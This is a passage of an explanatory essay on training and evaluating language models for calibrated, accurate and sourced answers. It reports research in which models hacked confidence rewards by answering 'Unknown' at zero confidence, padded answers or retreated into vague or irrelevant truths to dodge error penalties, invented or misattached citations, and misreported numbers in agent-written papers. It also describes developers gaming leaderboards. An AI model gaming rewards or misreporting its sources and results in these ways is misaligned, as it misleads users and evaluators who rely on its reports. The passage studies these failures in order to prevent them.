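They set three conditions for a reward under which this never pays:

- As stated confidence rises, a right answer earns more and a wrong answer earns less.
- The true probability gives the best expected reward.
- With honest numbers, the expected reward rises with the chance of being right.

A reward that meets the first two conditions meets the third exactly when, as stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Brier-1, the reward that Damani and colleagues used, passes because both earn 0. Brier-2 fails because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, and Log-1 fails because ln c falls without limit. Tan and colleagues also prove that the rewards meeting a slightly weaker form of these conditions are exactly the weighted bundles of threshold bets, apart from fixed amounts added for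 right and wrong answers.

They then trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, under each reward. The table shows its accuracy on DeepMath, a set of challenging maths problems, and on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | DeepMath easy | DeepMath medium | DeepMath hard | HotpotQA-Modified easy | HotpotQA-Modified medium | HotpotQA-Modified hard |
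|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier-1 | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions under Brier-2, and more than half of those to hard ones. This fits the theory, since hard questions are the ones where giving up gets a better score. On DeepMath, the model almost entirely stopped giving right answers. By the end of training, it might reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

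Such a reply deceives no one. An error penalty of L = 1 also rewards giving up below 50% confidence, so a mild case of confidence reward hacking resembles ordinary abstention. The damage on DeepMath was much greater, because the model failed even the easy problems, more than half of which it could otherwise solve.

The same flaw can stay hidden in testing. On BigMath, another set of maths problems, Brier-2 left accuracy almost unchanged, at 32% on the hard questions, although giving up would have earned a higher reward on many of them. A developer who tested the reward only on BigMath would have found nothing wrong. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when the reward hacking appears.

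Meeting the conditions does not guarantee good results either. The reward that weights all thresholds equally meets them, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath problems fell to 33% under it. Shrinking the log term of Log-1 to about a fifth of its size kept accuracy as high as under correctness-only training. *CalibraRL* (2026) instead guards against the loss of accuracy by giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracting a Brier penalty. A wrong answer therefore never scores above −1, however low its confidence.

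### One number for thirty claims

The experiments so far have tested single short answers, but a chatbot's reply often contains dozens of claims. If each of thirty sentences has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the reply has about a 21% chance of containing no mistakes. Giving that figure for the whole reply would be honest, but it would not help a reader find any mistakes.

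One extension trains a model to give several possible answers and a confidence level for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three possible diagnoses for a patient's symptoms, for example tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%, and applied the Brier score to each. The lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But the leading diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

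Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, went further by training models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A checking model rated each sentence's accuracy against reference documents. The log score, averaged over the sentences, rewarded confidence that matched the rating. The team trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions about people, places and things that had come up in real chatbot conversations.

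They then tested the Llama model on biographies. Before this training, the scores it gave its sentences were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Afterwards the correlation was 0.69, and the average squared error had fallen from 0.21 to 0.10. In one example, the trained model gave 10 to a correct sentence about King's College, Cambridge, and 2 to a false one about a piece of software.

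Zhang and colleagues designed the reward so that a model can write something false without penalty as long as it attaches a low confidence score, which protects only readers who heed the score. The reasoning of Tan and colleagues implies that this design is also risky, because a model could earn full marks by writing obvious falsehoods and scoring them 0. Zhang and colleagues report that this did not happen, and that length and accuracy held up. They had added other rewards, including one for informativeness, and a term that kept the model close to its starting point. Either may have prevented the model from exploiting the reward in this way. In another version of the training, the text was fixed and only the scores varied, so the model could not write falsehoods to earn reward.

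### Saying less, or saying it vaguely

Applying a stake sentence by sentence creates new ways to avoid losses. Under the reward that Damani and colleagues used, a sentence with an honestly stated confidence of p has an expected score of p². If the trainer averages the scores, a reply made up of sentences at 90% has an expected score of 0.81. Adding a useful sentence at 60%, with an expected score of only 0.36, lowers that average, so training favours leaving it out. If the trainer adds up the scores, every extra sentence raises the expected total and a platitude at 99% adds almost a full point, so training favours padding.

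Both effects appear in work on rewards that penalise errors in long answers without asking for a stated confidence. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes how penalising the share of false statements can lead a model to shorten its output or dilute its errors with true statements of little value. The developers therefore made the penalty depend on how well an answer performs the medical task.

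A model can give shorter answers without losing much correct information. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between its answer and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were false. The result depended on a second training term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. When the team weakened that term, the same reward produced brief, uninformative answers.

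They also tried rewarding the model for the share of its claims that a checker could support. It then drifted towards general statements that were trivially true, and its score on a test of overall answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

A model can also avoid penalties for errors by giving true but irrelevant information. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from early experiments at Meta. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then recited correct facts about immigration law.

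The Meta team measured the problem by training Llama-3.1-8B with different rewards. Rewarding only the share of correct claims raised that share from 45% to 70%, but a judging model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a bonus for the number of correct facts lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. Replacing the bonus with a reward for beating the original model's answer in relevance and quality raised the rate to 54.4%, with 68% of claims still correct. Training can therefore stop a model from becoming more accurate by giving less useful answers, but only with a second judge that can recognise a useful answer.

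A reproduction study gives reason to doubt how large such gains are. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested five training methods, including the Meta team's, on the same 8-billion-parameter model. On the common tests, none made the model clearly more factual than the untrained version, apart from one small gain and one that came from extreme brevity. The very brief method, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, at 37%, but produced only 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model.

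Amatya and colleagues also found that the Meta team's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and that 36% of the resulting biographies contained some. That share was no higher than for the other methods that gave long answers, so the reward favored padding but did not evidently cause more of it. Their runs used less training than the original papers, about a tenth of the published amount for the Meta method, and full training might produce better results.

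Vagueness is harder to judge because it is sometimes honest. If a model is 40% sure that the Menai bridge opened in 1826, that answer has an expected score of 0.16 under the Brier-based reward. If the checker accepts vaguer answers, "the mid-1820s" at 95% has an expected score of 0.90, and "the nineteenth century" at 99.9% has one of almost 1. Damani and colleagues prevented this by requiring an exact match with the key, but a checker that tests only whether each sentence in a long answer is true would accept the vaguer answers. For a customer, "the mid-1820s" may be the best available answer, while "the nineteenth century" leaves out information the model could have given.

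Several papers try to train or prompt models to give the right level of detail. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) proposes sampling a model's answer several times and finding the level of detail at which the samples agree. If the samples give different days in the same year, training teaches the model to give only the year. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) applies the idea to long texts, replacing uncertain claims with less specific ones. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that this approach could make a weak system look trustworthy just because it is vague, and recommends reporting how much detail remains alongside the share of claims that are supported. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) offers a check for the emptiest sentences, giving no credit to a sentence that the question alone supports. None of these measures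 scores vagueness as neatly as the Brier score scores confidence, because the value of an extra detail depends on what the reader needs it for.

### Beyond small models and answer keys

Damani, Tan, Zhang and their colleagues all worked with models of nine billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. The proof that honesty earns the highest reward holds for models of any size, but size may affect whether a model learns to be honest in training. A larger model might judge its own knowledge better, but it might also find a flaw in the reward more quickly. Damani and colleagues expect larger models in particular to give deliberately wrong answers if the reward scores only calibration.

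The need for a known answer is a more serious limit. A proper scoring rule makes a model report the probability that the checker will mark its answer right. Unless the checker is accurate, this is not the probability that the answer is right. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that marking errors can distort the confidence a model learns. If a rater regularly and mistakenly accepted 1819 as the Menai bridge's opening date, a model could earn the full reward by giving that date with 100% confidence.

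Automatic checkers of long answers make many mistakes, mostly by rejecting claims they should accept. Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore, a checker that looks for support on the web, with two human annotators. Where the humans agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If training used VeriScore to score a model's stakes, the model would learn to doubt true claims that are hard to find online. Checking the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web searches lowered the share of claims judged supported by about twenty percentage points. For many everyday questions, a developer has neither an answer key nor a reliable checker.

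The results on unfamiliar questions are the best available guide to what would happen there, and they are mixed. Training on HotpotQA roughly halved the calibration error on six other kinds of question, so the model had learned something general about its own reliability. But its confidence was still off by 21 points on average, compared with 3 points on questions like those it had trained on. A customer who sees "80% confident" beside an answer can't tell from the number whether to expect the larger error or the smaller one.

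## The case for public accuracy records

A public record of how a model's earlier answers turned out would help that customer. If the model had said "80% confident" on 1,000 medical questions and 800 of those answers proved right, the customer could trust that figure. If only 600 did, the customer would have to treat "80%" as closer to 60%. Outsiders can keep such a record without the developer's consent because they need only the model's answers and a way to check them. The record also gives the developer something to lose, as Thomas's history of correct answers about reliquaries does for him.

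### Track records for pundits and for models

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, includes a scheme called reliability tracking. Forethought complains that pundits face no consequences for bold, wrong predictions and go on to make new ones. Its proposed browser tool would show how accurate a public figure's or organisation's past statements on a topic had been, and would flag figures and organisations with bad records. Forethought wants a separate record for each topic because a general reputation mixes many things together and is easier to game.

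For AI systems, Forethought proposes "epistemic virtue evals", public tests of the habits that make a source trustworthy. One would use proper scoring rules to measure calibration. Another would ask a model the same question about two companies, one of them its own maker, to see whether it favours that maker. In a test of "pedantic mode", evaluators would list every claim a careful reader could attribute to the model and penalise any that could be read as false. Forethought wants regular leaderboards that journalists can understand, since it expects few other people to look up the results.

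In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research set out what AI systems that gather and produce knowledge would have to show before people rely on them. They ask for demonstrable competence, meaning that a system meets an agreed standard in each field before its wide release. Fixed question sets are not enough to test this, because facts change. A model that learns of a new pope, for example, should also revise what it says about the Church's likely positions.

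Marchal and colleagues also ask that AI systems make falsifiable claims, meaning claims that someone could prove wrong. A system should give the evidence for its claims and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. An accuracy record depends on falsifiability because nobody can score a claim as right or wrong if nothing could refute it.

### Building a record

Forethought outlines steps for tracking a person's accuracy that also work for a model, with small changes. Evaluators first collect answers and draw claims from them at random. Without random selection, the record would mostly contain errors that had made the news. Each factual claim counts separately, so "Telford designed the Menai bridge" and "it opened in 1819" are two claims, the first true and the second false.

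They then date each claim, because a statement about who is prime minister may be true in March and false in May. They also note the exact version of the model, its settings and whether it could search the web.

Checking the claims takes the most work. Forethought would compare factual claims with primary sources and predictions with what happened. For a vague claim, it suggests averaging the verdicts on each plausible reading. Where experts disagree, it would mark the claim as controversial or let readers choose which sources to trust. If readers choose, two of them could see different records for the same model.

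Next, evaluators sort the results by subject and by stated confidence. Suppose a model gets 2% of health claims wrong and 8% of legal ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 5%. A hospital that asks nine health questions for every legal one would see 2.6%, and a law firm with the opposite mix would see 7.4%.

Finally, they publish the record with the method and the individual verdicts, so that others can audit it. Forethought recommends this partly as protection against lawsuits from people with bad ratings. It also proposes tracking who deletes old claims and who makes interesting ones, because otherwise the safest way to get a good record would be to make only dull claims.

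Forethought estimates that AI checkers could assess one person's record for between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. Human checkers cost far more, since checking 1,500 claims at ten minutes each would take 250 hours.

### How many claims are enough?

Suppose a buyer wants to know which of two models makes fewer errors, when one is wrong 3% of the time and the other 5%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of checked claims needed for each model is approximately

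n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly finding a difference between two equally accurate models to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Here n = 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500. A typical result would be 45 false claims from the better model and 75 from the other.

| Error rates to tell apart | Checked claims per model |
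|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 90 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 3% and 5% | 1,500 |
| 3% and 4% | 5,300 |

Accuracy records need more claims as models improve and the gaps between them narrow. They also need more to cover each subject separately, and ten subjects would take 15,000 claims per model. Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, or about 143 per topic. That is enough to distinguish a 20% error rate from a 35% one on a single topic, but far too few to distinguish 3% from 5%.

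The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors in the same answer seldom are. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get most of a biography wrong. If evaluators took thirty claims from each answer and the correlation between errors in the same answer were only 0.1, they would need about 5,900 claims instead of 1,500. Taking one claim per answer avoids this increase. Giving both models the same questions also reduces the number needed, provided the models tend to miss the same ones.

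Checkers' mistakes further increase the number of claims needed to tell the two models apart. If a checker caught every false claim but also rejected 2% of the true ones, the models would appear to be wrong 4.9% and 6.9% of the time, and distinguishing them would take about 2,300 claims from each.

### What exists now

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists two factuality leaderboards, AA-Omniscience and one that uses the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). AA-Omniscience tests a model's recall of facts, while the HHEM leaderboard counts how many of a model's summaries contain something the source document does not support. A model could therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Neither leaderboard sorts answers by the model's stated confidence.

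Forecasting contests do score confidence. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, launched FutureEval in February 2026 to compare AI systems with people at predicting real events. It has a leaderboard where every model gets the same prompt, tournaments where developers' forecasting bots compete for $175,000 a year in prizes, and a comparison group of human forecasters. Metaculus (2026) points out that a model cannot have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet. The questions also have a date and, eventually, a clear outcome, which means that much of the work of building a record is already done.

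The contest results show that bots have improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the best bots against a team of ten professionals, where zero would be a tie. The score rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Chance could easily explain the small gap that remained in summer, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

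Ranking the bots against one another is harder. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. The ten best averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, but Metaculus put the typical confidence interval around each score at about 8.5 points, wider than the gap between first and tenth place. Each record also describes a bot that may combine several models with its own search tools, rather than the chatbot a customer would buy.

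Human baselines also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current models with unusually accurate human forecasters, but the institute last collected those people's forecasts in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since.

Skill at forecasting is only loosely related to getting facts right. A model that estimates the chance of a coalition government well may still get a bridge's date wrong. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, may be the closest working attempt at reliability tracking in Forethought's sense. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, it is trying to score news pundits' track records to decide which of them its forecasts should draw on.

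### A new version under an old name

Unlike a surveyor, who is the same person from one year to the next, an AI model can be replaced by a different one under the same name. When AA-Omniscience began in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed xAI's position mainly to right answers, and Anthropic's to avoiding wrong ones. By April 2026, the model with the lowest hallucination rate was a Grok, so anyone who had judged it by its predecessor would have been wrong about its main strength. Even releases with nearly identical names can differ. That same month, Artificial Analysis listed hallucination rates of 22% for Grok 4.20 "0309" and 17% for Grok 4.20 "0309 v2".

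Evaluators can rerun a fixed test on each new version of a model within days, but a record based on forecasts or real use takes longer to accumulate. Metaculus adds a model to its leaderboard only after the model has made enough forecasts to compare, and those forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. If a version stays on sale for six months and its questions take four months to settle, most of its record will become available when the version is nearly obsolete.

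Marchal and colleagues propose that AI agents carry a secure digital credential that includes the version of the model they run on, and that developers publicly log significant updates. Readers could then identify which accuracy record applies to an agent, though a newly released version would not yet have one.

The developer's history can fill part of the gap. People trust a newspaper even as its reporters come and go, because its editors and standards change more slowly. Likewise, three accurate releases in a row are some reason to expect a fourth. The Grok results suggest that this expectation should stay weak until the new version has been tested. Similarly, the policy of LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, is to label the score of a model tested before its release "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version (LMArena, 2025).

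A fixed test is quick to rerun, but its questions may differ from those that customers ask. For example, a customer may want a page of advice from a model that can look things up, and AA-Omniscience does not test that. A random sample of real conversations would be the closest match, but those conversations are private and only the developer holds them. An outside evaluator would need either the developer's cooperation or users who volunteer their chats, and volunteers may ask different questions from other users.

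### Choosing which results to publish

A developer with several candidate models can test them all and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on LMArena's Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes record preference, not accuracy, but developers would be just as tempted to do this on an accuracy leaderboard.

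The team combined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants before launching Llama 4, while a small company such as Reka had one. Developers did not have to publish the results, and the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

To test how much a second attempt could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

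Arena, as LMArena now calls itself, disputed much of this. It replied that any developer had been able to test several variants since March 2024. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was noise. It calculated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes raises a score by about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

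Both sides can be right about the identical copies, because the gap was noise and a developer who may choose between two noisy results will choose the higher. The same would happen on an accuracy record. Suppose a developer privately tests 27 copies of a model whose true error rate is 4%, each on a separate sample of 1,500 claims. By chance, the best copy will show an error rate of about 3%. Fresh claims checked after release would bring the figure back to about 4%, so the "preliminary" label is a good remedy for this kind of luck.

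It does less about unpublished results. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that Arena's first reply had avoided this point. If vendors can quietly withdraw their weaker entries, the leaderboard still encourages them to game it, and the public learns less about how good they are at building models. Singh and colleagues wanted every submitted score published permanently and private variants limited to a small number, such as three at a time. Under its later policy, LMArena still lets a developer test multiple unreleased variants and shares the results only with that developer.

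Old entries can disappear too. The study found that 205 of the 243 models had effectively stopped appearing in contests, though the official list of retired models had only 47. LMArena now keeps a public list of every model it retires. Keeping retired models visible matters more for an accuracy record than for a popularity ranking, because discontinued models make up most of a developer's history.

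Developers can also train models for the test. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test made from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not hold for the live leaderboard. But an accuracy record with fixed questions could have the same problem. Forethought suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time for this reason.

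### Politicians who know someone is checking

The case for public accuracy records assumes that speakers take more care when someone tracks their accuracy. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested this on 1,169 state legislators in nine American states before the November 2012 election. All nine states had a local branch of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The researchers sent a third of the legislators three letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election. Another third got letters saying only that a study of political accuracy was under way, and the rest got nothing.

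Over the next ten weeks or so, PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of statements by 1.3% of the legislators who got the warning, compared with 2.8% of the others. The warned legislators did not get noticeably less news coverage, so the difference was probably not just because they said less in public.

The percentages come from only 5 legislators in one group and 22 in the other two combined. The p-value was 0.028 on a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall, and would be about 0.056 on a two-sided test. The difference was not statistically significant for PolitiFact's ratings alone. The study also cannot rule out that the warned legislators spoke as often but made fewer specific claims.

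*Fact-checking as a deterrent* (University of Macau, 2023) later tried to repeat the result with a similar treatment around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial, measuring the accuracy of legislators' Twitter posts. Its abstract reports "limited evidence" of any effect.

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, used real fact-checks instead of letters. They followed 55 Italian members of parliament for sixteen weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had made a false statement the week before, and the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica published a check of one of their false statements. The ten checked politicians then made fewer false statements than the rest, by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks.

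The politicians spoke less, and a larger share of what they said was too vague to check, but they did not make more true statements. Some language models responded in the same way when training penalised false sentences. An accuracy record that gives only the share of checked claims that were true would favour politicians and models that do this, so it should also give the number of checkable claims per speech or answer.

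These studies apply to models only through their developers. A legislator who reads a warning letter can immediately decide to be more careful, but a model has no access to its own public record unless someone puts it in the prompt. Whether the model becomes more accurate depends on how its developer responds to the record.

### From a buyer's choice to a new model

Forethought describes a loop in which tests inform users, and users give developers a reason to build more trustworthy systems. Suppose an insurer uses a model to write letters containing 100,000 factual claims a month. Switching from a model with a 5% error rate to one with a 3% error rate would prevent 2,000 false claims a month. If each costs £5 to correct, the switch would save £10,000 a month, so an insurer that consults the accuracy record has a reason to pay up to that much more for the better model.

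The developer of the weaker model loses the contract but can look up where the model makes most of its errors. If they are mostly in insurance law, the developer might add legal questions to the model's training, with an error penalty or a Brier-based reward, then release a new version. The record later shows whether the change worked on questions the developer did not choose.

Public accuracy records give developers a reason to make errors rarer, but almost no reason to fix any particular error. In a record of 1,500 claims, one false date changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so no developer would retrain a model to correct the date of the Menai bridge. The incentive also depends on buyers caring about accuracy more than price, speed or skill at other tasks, and on rival models differing enough in accuracy for the difference to show in the record.

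Public accuracy records may have some effect even if few customers read them. Forethought argues that developers improve what they can measure, and a good public test gives them a target.

Marchal and colleagues would go further and have the public help set the level of factual error that is unacceptable for AI systems working on their own in fields such as medicine and law. A developer whose system exceeded that level would lose the whole market, a much larger penalty than losing one insurer. The limit would also have to allow for chance. A model would have to get no more than about 3% of a sample of 1,500 claims wrong to show with reasonable confidence that its true error rate was below 4%.

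## The case for requiring sources that can be checked

An accuracy record shows how often a model is wrong, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. A citation lets the customer check that answer. If a model dates the Menai bridge to 1826 and links to a local archive's page that gives the date, the customer can read the page without knowing anything about the model.

Sources could therefore help when a reader has no reputation to go on, as with a newly released model or an answer shown to a rater without the model's name. They also connect the claim to a publisher whose reputation is at stake, such as an archive that would be publishing a wrong date under its own name. Forethought proposes letting readers expand any claim into the chain of sources behind it, back to the original data, and suggests a button labelled "does the paper actually say that?" as one of the first products.

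Only 4% of people say they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, so raters, auditors and programs would have to do most of the checking.

### Quoting evidence for the rater

Two early projects tried to make the raters' part of this work easier. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, which the program saved with their page titles. It then wrote an answer citing the saved passages. It learned to do this from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, mostly to answer questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team trained a reward model on most of these comparisons.

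The passages let raters judge whether a claim was supported rather than whether it was true, which Nakano and colleagues argue people can do more accurately and with less disagreement. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Other raters preferred its answers, with the citations removed, to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

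*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model built at DeepMind that backed each answer with a quotation. The system sent the question to Google and gave the model text from the pages it found. The model then wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quotation. The software could restrict the quotation to exact text from that page, which stopped the model from inventing quotations, though it could still choose a bad one.

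Raters marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers, and the team trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. On 115 factual questions, the best version gave a plausible and supported answer 80% of the time, close to the 84% for answers and passages that human annotators had picked. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, it did so 67% of the time. When the system could say "I don't know" to the 30% of questions where its answers scored lowest, these rates rose to at least 90% and 80%, respectively, on the remaining questions.

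Much of the gain came from choosing among answers. On the factual questions, 50% of GopherCite's first attempts met the standard, compared with 80% for the attempt the reward model scored highest out of 64. Choosing this way protects the reader but doesn't change the model that writes the answers. Reinforcement learning, which does change the model, raised the success rate of first attempts to 61%.

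### What a supporting quotation does not prove

Menick and colleagues also tried GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22% true, so at least 37% were supported but untrue. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

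The need for a quotation contributed to these errors. A model can quote the slogan to support the false claim that Red Bull makes people grow wings, but there may be no page stating that it doesn't. Similarly, "No US president was ever an AI researcher" follows from a list of every president's occupations, but may not follow from any single sentence that a model could quote. Requiring a quotation for every claim would favour claims that somebody has already written down, including false ones.

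An accurate quotation can also mislead. One study may convince a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues concede that their training rewarded models for choosing references that raters would find convincing, even if those references misrepresented the overall evidence. Both teams suggest debate as a remedy, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim.

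### Counting supported claims and supporting citations

Researchers usually measure citation support by citation recall, which is the share of claims that have a supporting source, and citation precision, which is the share of citations that support the claim attached to them.

| Sentence | Citations | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Telford designed the bridge. | 2 | 2 |
| Work on it began in 1819. | 1 | 1 |
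| It opened in 1826. | 0 | 0 |
| It links Anglesey to the mainland. | 1 | 1 |
| It carries the A5 road. | 1 (a page about the nearby railway bridge) | 0 |

Three of the five sentences have a supporting source, so recall is 60%. Four of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 80%. All five sentences are true, including the two without support.

Either precision or recall is easy to raise on its own. Deleting the link to the railway page raises precision to 100% but doesn't support any more claims. Attaching ten links to every sentence would probably raise recall, since one of them may well support the sentence, but the reader would have to find it among the other nine.

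The score also depends on which text counts as the source. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, checked 128 factual claims from a system that answers residents' questions about data centres. The material the system retrieved supported 98.4% of the claims, but the source cited in the same sentence as the claim supported only 89.1%. A stricter judge lowered the 98.4% figure to 90.6%.

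### Four ways a citation can fail

Answer A in the earlier example said that the Menai bridge opened in 1819 and gave a link. Four different things could be wrong with such a link:

- **The source is invented.** The heritage page does not exist, as in the original example.
- **The source is real but does not support the claim.** The page describes the bridge's chains and gives no opening date.
- **The source supports the claim but is itself wrong.** The page gives 1819 as the opening year.
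- **The model picked the source after forming the answer.** It produced 1819 from memory and then looked for a page that agreed.

A source found afterwards may still be good, and people often remember a fact before they look up a reference for it. But a search for a page that agrees with the claim will succeed even if nine pages in ten give 1826 instead. GopherCite wrote its answer before its quotation. It already had the search results, so the quotation may well reflect what the answer was based on, but Menick and colleagues say their method does not guarantee this.

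### Audits of news, medicine and research

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covers 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. Twenty-two public broadcasters, working in 14 languages, collected the answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

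The 31% covers several kinds of failure, including answers with no source. About 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced links to pages that did not exist, including some on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted the articles. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the report it cited does not. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". Other answers cited unsuitable sources, such as a satirical column about Tesla or, in an answer about Chinese exports, an eBay listing.

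The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because the questions asked each assistant to rely on a particular broadcaster where possible, and that broadcaster's journalists then marked the answers. The assistants were also improving, as the share of answers with any significant problem in the BBC's own results fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. But Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* ("How artificial intelligence distorts the news"), reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results to the international audit.

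A smaller test separates broken links from unsupported claims. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for Québec's five most important news stories, with a link to at least one article for each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, 311 of the 839 links led to an article, and 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. Citation precision was therefore about 17% for all links and 46% for links that led to an article.

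The SourceCheckup evaluation tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements in models' answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, reports that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model had looked up documents first. The paper adds that a source that supports a claim may still be inadequate for the reader's purpose. For example, a trial in adults may be a poor guide to a child's dose.

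AI agents that run experiments and write papers about them create a similar problem, but the source of each number should be the agent's own files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from 18 such papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were either settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 had the right source, 47 came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run, and 6 had no source in the files. The sample overrepresented numbers that a checker had already passed, so the true share of unsupported numbers is probably higher than in these counts.

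After adjustment for the sampling, about 81% of the unsupported numbers were real results in the wrong place. Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or gave a new method the score of the method it was meant to outperform. A search for invented numbers would miss most of these errors.

### What automatic checkers catch

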